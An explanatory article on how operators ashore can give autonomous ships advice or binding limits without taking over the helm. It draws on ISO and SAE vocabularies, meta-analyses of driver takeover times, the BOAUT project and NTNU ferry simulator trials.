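# How a human operator can advise an autonomous ship without taking over the controls

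## What does it mean to advise an autonomous ship instead of taking control?

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its navigation without human control. Regulators call such vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. An operator supervises one or more of them from a remote operations centre, usually ashore. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) describe this as a shift of crew from ship to shore. The work becomes mainly supervision, as Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, and the operator loses the physical cues of being aboard and depends on technology to replace them.

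The software on an autonomous ship will eventually misread a situation. The operator can then take direct control by setting the rudder, thrust, heading or speed in place of the planner, the software that chooses the route and the manoeuvres to avoid collision. Or the operator can give the planner input, such as a fact it lacks or a limit it must respect, and let the ship keep steering itself. Such input counts as advice here, even when it is binding. For example, if the operator tells the ship to stay 500 metres from a wreck, that limit is binding, but the planner still chooses the route around the wreck.

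The best-known official scale of ship autonomy has no obvious place for advising a ship without controlling it. The scale comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and has four degrees, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The IMO's non-mandatory code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). At degree one, seafarers aboard work with automated decision support. At degree two, the ship is controlled remotely but still has seafarers on board, and at degree three it is controlled remotely with no crew on board. At degree four, the ship's own systems determine what it does. An operator who tells a degree-four ship that a buoy has drifted is neither controlling it remotely nor leaving it to operate alone.

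Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, object to any scale of this kind. They consider autonomy either present or absent, depending on whether people can trust the automation under the current conditions. They give the example of a ship's autopilot, which is autonomous when there is no obstacle ahead for a sufficient time, because it can then sail the ship without anyone watching. Among obstacles, the same autopilot is merely automatic, because somebody has to keep checking that its course is still safe. It is autonomous again if it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts an operator early enough, although the autopilot itself does the same thing in all three cases.

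### From the sensors to the rudder

Following the ship's software from one end to the other helps show where advice could enter. Designs differ, but the software is usually a chain of five parts.

The software first collects data from radar, cameras, satellite positioning, and receivers for the automatic identification system, a radio broadcast in which ships report their own position, course and speed. From these data it builds a situation picture, a list of the objects around the ship with an estimate of what each one is, where it is and how it is moving. A route planner plots waypoints for the whole voyage, while a collision-avoidance planner plans minutes ahead. The collision-avoidance planner compares the situation picture with the intended track and, if something will come too close, chooses a change of course or speed that follows the collision regulations, the international rules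 on which ship gives way and how. Steering control then turns the chosen course and speed into rudder and engine commands.

Much of the collision-avoidance planner's judgment can rest on one small calculation. Let **r** be the position of another craft relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. If both hold their course and speed, the distance between them is smallest at time

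t\* = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the distance at that moment, the closest point of approach, is

d\* = |**r** + t\***v**|.

A simple planner compares d\* with a required minimum and manoeuvres if d\* is smaller.

The Boundaries of Autonomy project, a study of remote operations centres by KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and several partners, gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which a kayak is about to turn back into the ship's path. To use invented numbers, suppose the ship is travelling at 5 metres per second, just under 10 knots. The kayak is 600 metres ahead and 180 metres to starboard, moving directly away from the ship's track at 1.5 metres per second. The formula gives a closest approach of about 345 metres, 100 seconds from now. If the required minimum is 200 metres, the planner has no reason to act. But if the paddler turns round now and comes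 back at the same speed, the closest approach is zero, in two minutes.

The sensors have measured the kayak correctly and the arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the kayak will hold its course and speed is wrong. A person looking at the camera picture might well realize this, for instance because the rest of the paddler's group is waiting on the other side of the channel. The operator then has one piece of information that the ship lacks, but would not necessarily be better at handling the ship.

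That knowledge could enter the chain at several points. The operator could correct the situation picture by marking the kayak as likely to turn, raise the minimum distance that the collision-avoidance planner has to keep, or give the route planner a stretch of water to avoid. In each case the software still works out the manoeuvre. At the last link the operator can set the rudder or the engine, which leaves the planner nothing to decide. A fact given early leaves the most work to the planner, which can weigh it against its other data, but the outcome then depends on the planner interpreting the fact correctly. A rudder order needs no interpretation, but the operator then has to avoid every other vessel in the area without the planner's help.

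### The operator's modes in the ISO vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for autonomous ships, *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022), defines four operator control modes. Each mode is a class of actions to expect from the crew or from operators ashore. The mode can change during a voyage and can differ between the ship's functions.

| Mode | What the operator does | Examples in the ISO text | What is left to the ship |
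|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches, without acting on any necessary process | Adjusting cameras or external lights; inspecting trends in performance | Everything |
| Strategic control | Issues fleet-wide instructions on which functions the automation should use | The equivalent of a master's standing orders | Every decision within those instructions |
| Tactical control | Influences the conclusion that the automation reaches, for a particular purpose | Changing the minimum closest point of approach, or the port of destination | The avoidance manoeuvre or the route itself |
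| Direct control | Controls a specific function or parameter | Changing a waypoint; overriding which generators stand by | Whatever the operator has not set |

Tactical control is the closest to advice. In the kayak case, an operator who raises the minimum distance from 200 to 400 metres is using tactical control as the vocabulary describes it, because the ship still plans the manoeuvre itself. Telling the ship that the kayak will probably turn is harder to classify. It influences the conclusion, but the ISO examples are all settings and goals, not facts about the outside world.

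Direct control is also a broad category in this vocabulary. It includes moving a single waypoint, even though the ship may still steer to the new waypoint and avoid traffic on the way. A narrower test is who steers. Under that test, a moved waypoint is binding advice, and only rudder, thrust, heading or speed orders that override the planner are direct control. The narrower test suits the present question better because the burden on the operator changes when they take over the steering. Moving a waypoint takes one decision, whereas steering takes a continuous series of them, each requiring an up-to-date grasp of the surroundings.

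Rødseth and Wennersberg describe operation as a cooperation between people and automation in which only one of them is in control at any time, so they would resist the idea that both can share the work at the same moment. They regard even an operator who can only veto the automation's proposals as being in control. This view makes it clear at all times who is responsible. But if every substantive input from shore puts the operator in control, then mentioning a kayak is formally equivalent to taking the helm, and designers have little reason to build anything in between.

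### Assistance and driving on the road

Makers of driverless cars have faced the same problem and distinguish advice from control more sharply. J3016, the standard vocabulary for road vehicles from the engineering body SAE International (2021), defines the dynamic driving task as all the real-time work of driving in traffic, from steering and braking to watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The task excludes choosing the destination and waypoints. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs part or all of this task in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated system's control of the vehicle's motion. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere provides "information or advice" when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still performs the whole driving task, however much help it gets.

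The definition comes with two examples. In the first, a driverless vehicle reports that it cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a remote assistant gives it a new path, which it then drives. In the second, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The bag is the closest road equivalent of the kayak, because the person identifies one object more accurately than the vehicle did and the vehicle does the rest.

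Ship and road standards classify similar instructions differently, which can mislead anyone applying evidence from one field to the other. SAE International's road definition counts a new path as assistance, while ISO's ship definition counts a changed waypoint as direct control. A new port of destination is an example of tactical control at sea, but the road standard expressly excludes the choice of destination from remote assistance and treats it as part of dispatching. The road terms are also still changing. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a GlobalAutoRegs entry, records a proposal to clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", two terms in a draft United Nations regulation, were always meant to have the same meaning. Both apply when a vehicle needs support with tactical functions but continues to do all the driving.

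A larger difference is how much time the operator has. In the example of the bag, the car has already reached what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, so a remote assistant can take time to look. The British vocabulary from the standards body BSI (2023) even excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. By contrast, one cannot in general define a completely safe state for a ship against every outside force or threat, as Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean notes in his paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). A ship that stops its engine still drifts, and other traffic still has to get past it. Advice will therefore often have to reach a moving ship within minutes, and in the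 kayak case within two.

Remote assistance on the road usually begins when the vehicle sends a request. The industry's best-practice document, AVSC (2023), lists conditions that exceed the system's design capabilities as triggers for a request. The ship with the kayak ahead sends no request because it calculates that the kayak will pass at a comfortable distance.

### The conditions a ship is built for

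Whether a vehicle asks for help depends on whether it can tell that it has reached its limits. Engineers describe those limits as the operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated function is meant to work. SAE International's examples for road vehicles include fair weather, low-speed traffic and a fenced-off military base by daylight. Rødseth's paper in Lee and Rødseth applies the idea to ships and expands it, with a list that includes geography, other traffic, weather and visibility, the characteristics of the vessel, navigational aids, port facilities and communications. He then divides the domain into the states that the automation normally controls and those that only the operator controls.

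That division matters because a ship's designers expect people to take part in normal running. ISO therefore uses the term "operational envelope" for both the operating conditions and the operator control modes that go with them. The operator can steer through a crowded strait as a planned part of the voyage and still be inside the envelope. The ship enters a fallback state, which has to keep the risk tolerable, only when it can no longer stay within the envelope.

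Rødseth and Wennersberg add that, within the design domain, the period over which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator must be longer than the time the operator would need to understand the situation and take over (a time that researchers have measured far more often in cars than at sea). They write this as T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>, where T<sub>DL</sub> is the minimum deadline and T<sub>MR</sub> is the maximum response time. As long as this condition holds, the operator is free to do other things. They assume a control room like the one proposed in MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, where one operator looks after up to six ships and passes the harder incidents to colleagues in a back office.

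The scheme works only if the ship can reliably predict when it will need an operator. A calm channel by daylight with one kayak in it may be entirely within the ship's design domain, but the planner can still get the prediction wrong. If it wrongly predicts a closest approach of 345 metres, it calculates that no operator will be needed for some time, and no alert sounds. Only an operator who happens to be watching that ship out of the six is likely to catch the error, and taking direct control would mean turning away from the other five.

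### The Boundaries of Autonomy project

Researchers in the project that supplied the kayak also explicitly raised the question of advice. According to KTH's *BOAUT* page, the project ran from 2020 to 2021 with funding from Lloyd's Register and the University of York, and its other members were Carmenta, RISE, Vindö Marin and Undheim Systems. The final report followed in February 2022.

An autonomous ship leaves its planned path when it detects a hazard, but a deviation caused by false information or a fault may itself lead to a collision. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* page describes a project to find out how operators ashore can detect and diagnose such deviations in time to act. The project did not set out to study advice. The researchers defined an operational design domain for monitoring ships near the coast and built tools and scenarios around it. Eight maritime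 practitioners then took part in scripted trials of two to three hours, using a display of simulated traffic.

These trials led to the view that the operator's role is to handle what designers did not foresee, since designers will automate whatever they can foresee. Monitoring alone does not equip anyone for that role. According to Finding 6 of the final report, operators must be able to give cues to the ship's reasoning. In the kayak example, the operator contributes a single expectation about a single object, and the ship needs some means of receiving it. The report warns that with too little research on such means, operators may be left with full control as their only option. The University of York page lists three topics that need more attention. One is this same problem of supporting the ship's artificial intelligence with human insight without resorting to full control, and another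 is the danger that operators will be unfairly blamed for breakdowns they had no meaningful way to influence.

The reasoning behind Finding 6 is persuasive, but it assumes that designers who did not foresee a situation still foresaw the cue that would resolve it. A button marked "this craft may turn" helps with the kayak only because somebody thought of craft that turn. In a novel event, the operator may have no suitable way to express the problem, whereas direct control, though clumsy, works even in cases nobody anticipated. The finding therefore supports adding a channel for advice but gives no reason to remove direct control.

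The trials provide limited evidence. Eight practitioners can reveal a concern but cannot show how common it is, and this Scandinavian sample represents only one seafaring culture. They used a prototype display, so a better one might remove some of their difficulties. The claim on the University of York page to have "demonstrated and validated" how operators can detect hazardous deviations is strong for a study of this size. The project rightly claimed less about advice, because nobody in the trials sent a cue to a ship and watched how it responded. Finding 6 records a need that experienced people and the researchers recognised, but it does not measure whether a ship that receives such cues sails more safely than one whose operator takes the controls.

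## How well do drivers take over from an automated car?

The case for advising a ship depends partly on what happens when a person has to take control instead. Most of the evidence comes from studies of cars, nearly all of them done in driving simulators. Researchers mostly study what SAE International calls conditional automation, or level 3, in which the car does all the driving. The driver may look away from the road but must take back control on request. The request is usually a sound, a message on the dashboard or a vibration in the seat. Because the car initiates the change of control, these are strictly handovers, but researchers call them takeovers.

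### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading when the take-over request sounds has to notice it, look up, understand what is happening on the road, decide what to do, brake or steer, and then settle back into steady driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the process in much the same way, with a separate step for getting hands and feet back to the controls. The steps can overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still scanning the road.

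Takeover time, the usual measure, covers only part of how well drivers take over. It runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver first intervenes. Many studies set the threshold for intervening at two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel, which a driver can reach without knowing the reason for the request. A driver can brake knowing little more than that something is wrong, but choosing a lane requires knowing where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. A driver can therefore act quickly without yet fully understanding the situation.

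In experiments, some drivers have taken over by the usual measure without regaining full control of the car. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, describes a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could then do nothing further to prevent a collision.

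### What lengthens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and combined both approaches in one statistical model. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

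Comparisons within an experiment are the best evidence about causes, because only one thing differs between the two conditions. The time budget in the first row runs from the takeover request to the last moment when acting still helps.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Experiments compared |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
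| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film, instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
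| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The combined model shows how such conditions add up. Leaving out its error terms and its allowances for missing data, it has the form

ln T = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where T is the average takeover time and each x is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it does not. Because the left side is a logarithm, each condition multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The baseline case is an urgent level 3 takeover with a sound alert, in which the driver is doing a visual task with free hands and can ignore other traffic. The model puts this at 2.15 seconds. A handheld device has a coefficient of 0.231, which multiplies the time by about 1.26 and gives 2.71 seconds. If the situation is also not urgent and the driver has to take account of other traffic, the coefficients work out at about 5.2 seconds.

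Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. When drivers have time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care, and a short one often comes with harsh braking or steering, so Zhang and colleagues advise against designing for a low average takeover time.

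The average of 2.72 seconds is also a poor guide to the time a driver needs, because crashes come from the slowest responses and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. They also did not analyse the quality of takeovers, although later work sometimes cites them as if they had. For example, Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credit the meta-analysis with finding that longer budgets improve performance. That conclusion comes from Radlmayr and Bengler's earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise in their introduction.

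### Takeovers without urgency

Most early experiments put drivers in an emergency, with a crashed car ahead and a few seconds to avoid it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) argued in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* that planned takeovers, such as when leaving a motorway, would be far more common, so they measured how long drivers take to resume control when they are not under time pressure.

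Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour in moderate traffic. The drivers spent one automated drive watching the system and another reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a dashboard symbol prompted them to take control or hand it back, and the researchers had told them to comply only when they felt safe. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. In the earlier papers that the researchers reviewed, it was about 2.5 seconds.

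The spread of response times matters more than the medians. Individual responses ranged from 2 to nearly 26 seconds among drivers who were watching and from 3 to 21 seconds among those who were reading. Eriksson and Stanton conclude that a system designed for the average driver excludes many others. Responses may be slower on a real journey, because people who change over every half minute or so are in practice and expect the next prompt, unlike a driver who has been reading for an hour.

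### Forty seconds of unsteady steering

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tracked drivers' steering and gaze for a minute after the automation switched off, to find out what happens after the driver's first action. They analysed data from 37 people in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off after every six minutes of use in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more in another.

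In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car wandered more in its lane. Steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

The car held its lane well for the first ten seconds, probably because it was already pointing the right way and the driver had barely begun to steer. A researcher who measured only those ten seconds would have wrongly concluded that the takeover was smooth.

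The delay will not always be forty seconds. The automation switched off without warning, which Eriksson and Stanton suggest may have lengthened it. Merat and colleagues also found that drivers had steadier gaze and better steering control when the automation switched off at a fixed time than when it switched off because they were looking away. They conclude that drivers do better when they expect the switch. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of distraction.

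### The out-of-the-loop problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before automated cars existed. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controllers and stepped in when something went wrong. She observed that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones.

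One difficulty is monitoring. Bainbridge drew on research showing that even a motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Another is that people who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

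She also noticed that people build up an understanding of a running process slowly. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no such period and must decide what to do with very little information.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with an expert system to help, varied how much of the decision the system made, and then had the system fail. Under full automation, people had lower situation awareness than when they worked manually, and they took longer to decide after the system failed. The loss was smaller when people kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attribute it mainly to people passively receiving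 an answer instead of actively working out the problem. If so, someone can be looking at the right screen and still lose situation awareness.

That result favours designs that give a supervisor decisions to make, such as what advice to give. But the participants made discrete navigation choices in a laboratory and did not steer a moving vehicle, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular arrangement on a car or ship.

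### Adaptive time budgets and expert drivers

Liang (2026) addresses the variation between drivers in a TU Delft dissertation, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, and argues against giving everyone the same notice. Many experiments allow seven seconds, a convention that goes back to a 2013 study, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten. Eriksson and Stanton recorded some responses that took much longer than ten seconds, even when drivers had no competing task.

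More notice is not always better. If the request comes long before the driver can see any reason for it, the driver may take it for a false alarm and pay less attention. Liang therefore proposes using data from simulator experiments to predict how long a driver will need in a given situation, and setting the time budget accordingly. This suits roadworks or the end of an automated stretch of motorway, which the car can detect well in advance. Liang leaves out sudden events, such as an obstacle entering the lane, because the car has to respond to those with an automatic manoeuvre. The method also depends on accurate predictions, since underestimating the time needed would leave the slowest drivers with too little.

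Drivers' thoughts during a takeover are harder to measure than how quickly they brake. To study them, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2025), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in real Dutch traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a concealed professional driver drove. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over.

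When requested to take over, the assessors almost always pressed the buttons immediately and worked out what was happening as they did so or afterwards. One agreed that his response had been a startle reaction. If a request had no obvious cause, they started searching for one, sometimes without success. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because the car was driving too slowly or leaving a gap that other drivers might cut into. Although the system allowed them to look away, most kept watching the traffic.

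The study supports the idea that action comes before understanding, but less strongly than it seems. The researchers had told the assessors to take control immediately when a request was urgent, so their quick button presses partly reflect that instruction. Pressing too soon also carried no risk, because the concealed driver kept the car safe. The researchers used a language model to identify themes in the transcripts. Two other models gave similar results, but the study included only eight experts. The assessors' search for a cause is the more useful finding, because nobody had told them to look for one.

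### What helps, and whether it works on real roads

The evidence suggests that people may still be able to take over well. Drivers in the meta-analysis were about a second faster the second time, though some of that gain may have come from expecting another request in the same session, an expectation that would fade in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers rather than inventing new kinds of alert. The assessors' vigilance also suggests that expertise helps, although they knew they were in an experiment.

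Good alerts also help drivers take over. Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, had 30 people watch a television series in a simulator and alerted them seven seconds before a collision. Drivers took over fastest when the alert combined image, sound and vibration. They took over about as quickly with sound and vibration as with sound and an image, but braked harder with sound and vibration. An alert can evidently make drivers act sooner without improving what they do.

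Longer notice gives drivers a chance to look before they act, provided the car detects its limits in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports that, in tests of two real vehicles in situations beyond their capabilities, the request to take over came on average only about half a second before the car left its lane. Drivers took longer than that to respond, on average, even in the quickest condition in the meta-analysis. Simulator studies that guarantee seven seconds' notice leave out this problem, because the experimenter always knows the hazard is coming.

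Simulator results may also differ from how drivers behave on the road. Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used real cars. People in a simulator run no physical risk and may feel less need to hurry, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road studies in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. They also cite a road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of watching the road ahead. The reaction times from simulators may therefore be too long, but the slow recovery of attention does not seem to be caused by the simulator. Zhang and colleagues reasonably trust the direction of simulator effects more than the exact number of seconds.

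### From the driver's seat to the remote operations centre

Ship operators are also likely to find it hard to stay vigilant, and may well find it harder than drivers do. An operator who watches a ship cross open water for hours is more like Bainbridge's plant operators than a driver in a traffic jam. After an alert, the ship operator also has to rebuild an understanding of the situation by finding the other vessels, working out which ones matter and anticipating their movements. Reaching the controls quickly does not shorten any of these steps.

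These timings do not carry over to ships. A few seconds spent moving hands to a wheel are critical in a car but hardly matter on a ship with two minutes until it meets a kayak. With minutes available, an operator might check the situation before acting, as the unhurried drivers did. But the studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed gave drivers only 0 to 30 seconds, so car research offers little evidence of how people use longer periods. A ship also responds to its rudder far more slowly than a car responds to its wheel, so the 40 seconds of unsteady steering are a poor guide to how long an operator would need.

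A driver sits inside the vehicle, feels it move and can see the road by looking up, but a remote operator has none of these cues. The driver also has only one vehicle to think about. Someone supervising six ships must first work out which one needs help, where it is and what it was trying to do, and the car experiments include no such step. In 486 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis, the driver had also received a request, whereas the ship approaching the kayak doesn't send one.

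Takeover times from cars therefore cannot serve as the maximum response time in Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for leaving a ship unattended. A figure such as 2.72 seconds is an average, and it covers only the time until the driver first touches the controls, which excludes much of the time an operator needs to understand the situation.

An operator who advises skips the last step of the takeover, because the ship never stops steering itself. The operator still has to notice and understand the situation, though perhaps only as much of it as the advice requires. An operator needs to understand only the kayak to tell the planner that it may turn, but would also need to know about everything else nearby to steer around it.

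## How long does a takeover take at sea, and what goes wrong?

Researchers have timed far fewer takeovers on ships than in cars. The most detailed figures come from a simulator at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), where people supervised small passenger ferries and had to step in when a ferry met traffic it could not handle. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested how five factors affected the operators' performance. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used collision data from the same laboratory to estimate how often operators fail. Both papers report 32 participants and nearly identical conditions, so they almost certainly describe the same experiment and do not independently confirm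 each other.

Half of the participants held Norwegian navigation licences and half regularly played video games. Each did a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and then a takeover, in which they had to detect the event themselves. Beforehand they watched the screens for either 5 or 30 minutes. They were responsible for one ferry or three, they had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent an accident, and some had a decision support system. Because the handover came first, practice may have helped them in the takeover, which would make the lack of an alert seem less harmful than it was.

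### A ferry that stops for one boat

The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, a real 8.4-metre vessel that NTNU designed to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It crossed at 3 knots while 7-metre boats sailed up and down the canal at about 5 knots.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, when one boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a full stop to let it pass, as the real ferry would. Stopping left the ferry in the path of a second boat, and it could not deal with two boats at once. If the operator did nothing, the second boat hit it. The researchers set the available time by choosing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, that works out at about 50 metres away for the 20-second condition and 150 metres for the 60-second one. To take over, the operator pressed a button on a control panel and then steered with a joystick.

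The table gives the share of trials in which the operator took control before the collision.

| Available time | Request to take over | One ferry, fewer than ten other boats | Three ferries, fifteen other boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | No | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | No | 100% | 100% |

Available time had the clearest effect on takeover time. If available time made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments (p < 0.0001). Having a request (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries and boats (p = 0.035) also affected takeover time, less clearly but still to a statistically significant degree.

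The percentages are imprecise because each combination had an average of only eight trials (32 people did two trials each, spread over eight combinations). The difference between 75% and 100% may therefore reflect just two people and could easily be due to chance. The drop from 75% to zero is much harder to explain by chance.

### In time, but too close

Everyone who had 60 seconds took control in time, but Cheng and colleagues counted any takeover before the collision as timely. The result doesn't show that a minute is enough, because an operator who pressed the button two seconds before impact would also have counted as timely, even though they could have done little to avoid the collision.

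Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far away the two boats were when the operator took over. They called a takeover adequate if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and a boat. In their statistical model, the probability of an adequate takeover was about 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. They took those probabilities from the experiment, so the model is based on the same few dozen trials and adds no new evidence.

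Operators also steered poorly after taking over. Only a quarter to a third of those who had 60 seconds kept the ferry more than 15 metres from both boats. Averaged over all the conditions, the model gives a 12% probability that the operator handled the ferry adequately, which required both a safe distance and a deliberate strategy for avoiding the collision, and a 13% probability that the operator failed outright.

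Operators who had only 20 seconds never came too close to both boats after taking over, while some who had 60 seconds did. This is probably because the steering figures leave out ten trials in which the ferry collided before the operator took over. All the late takeovers in the table were in the 20-second condition, so the comparison excludes the slowest operators in that condition. In three more trials, the ferry collided after the operator took over.

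The 15-metre limit is a rule of thumb, and a navigator who deliberately passed 12 metres behind a boat would have scored badly. The navigators described their strategies in interviews, and may have recalled plans they did not have at the time. Even so, the results resemble those from studies of cars, where drivers could also respond promptly without regaining full control.

### Supervising several ships

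Three ferries were harder to supervise than one, and Veitch and colleagues report an effect in the same direction. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the probability of a failed takeover is 31% in the harder condition and about 6% in the easier one, with both figures averaged from the table in the same way.

An operator with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, work out whether any was in danger and decide which to take over. A request to take over removes much of that search, which may be why it made the greatest difference to operators who had three ferries and 20 seconds to act. Three quarters of them took over in time with a request, and none did without one.

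The harder condition, however, had both more ferries and more traffic, so some of the effect may come from the fifteen other boats. A remote operations centre therefore cannot use these results to decide how many ships to give each operator. The experiment also did not go as far as the six ships per operator that Rødseth and Wennersberg assume. It does show that the number of ships and the available time have to be set together, since operators with three ferries did as well as the others when they had a full minute.

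An operator supervising six ships has a further problem if two of them need help at once. If each incident takes one minute to understand and two more to resolve, the operator can't look at the second ship for three minutes, and can act on it only after four minutes instead of one.

### Skill and boredom

The licensed navigators did no better than the gamers. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of experience on any of their measures, and the two groups' takeover times were practically indistinguishable (p = 0.99). Veitch and colleagues conclude that both groups had skills that transferred to the task but neither excelled.

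This experiment alone does not justify hiring gamers. With sixteen people in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference. The task also suited people used to a joystick and a screen, since the ferry was small, slow and easy to stop. A navigator's training would probably matter more on a large ship, where the operator has to judge minutes in advance how the ship will turn and what other crews expect under the collision regulations.

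In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported an advantage for gamers when skill was combined with supervising several vessels and with decision support, and an effect of longer monitoring on performance when combined with time pressure. The published abstract mentions neither combination and describes the effects of monitoring time as minor. The later wording is safer because effects that appear only in combinations of conditions are each based on very few people.

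Thirty minutes of monitoring made people more bored, and Cheng and colleagues linked monitoring time to how close the boats were at takeover, but not to how soon operators took over. Half an hour is a mild test, though, because a watch in a remote operations centre would presumably last for hours. The researchers chose that length because people probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial ended at about the time problems should begin.

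The experiment also excluded failures to watch the screens or notice an alert, both of which matter a great deal in practice. The researchers told participants to keep monitoring and made sure that they could see and hear the request. The failure rates therefore apply to operators who were already paying attention.

Cheng and colleagues chose 20 and 60 seconds after trying out the task on volunteers. Their study wasn't designed to establish how long a takeover needs, and they conclude only that a sufficient time is most likely more than 20 seconds. Later work gives a similar figure, "around or more than 20 seconds", for someone already in the control room, citing their paper and an experiment on highly automated inland vessels. At least on the NTNU ferries, many operators failed when they had 20 seconds, so it would be a mistake to design for that as a normal response time.

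### Captains called to the bridge

Captains of ocean-going ships already take over at short notice. The officer on watch may call a captain who is resting or working elsewhere on board and has little idea of what is wrong. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running without them. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, published in September 2025, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for an autonomous ship that calls for help.

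In an online survey, 47 master mariners estimated how long they would need to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The estimates did not correlate with experience.

The captains also recalled their most stressful and most recent calls. In the most stressful, they took 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes to act. In the most recent, they took 3.2 minutes and had 10.3. Wróbel and colleagues infer that captains hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and judge its urgency once they are there.

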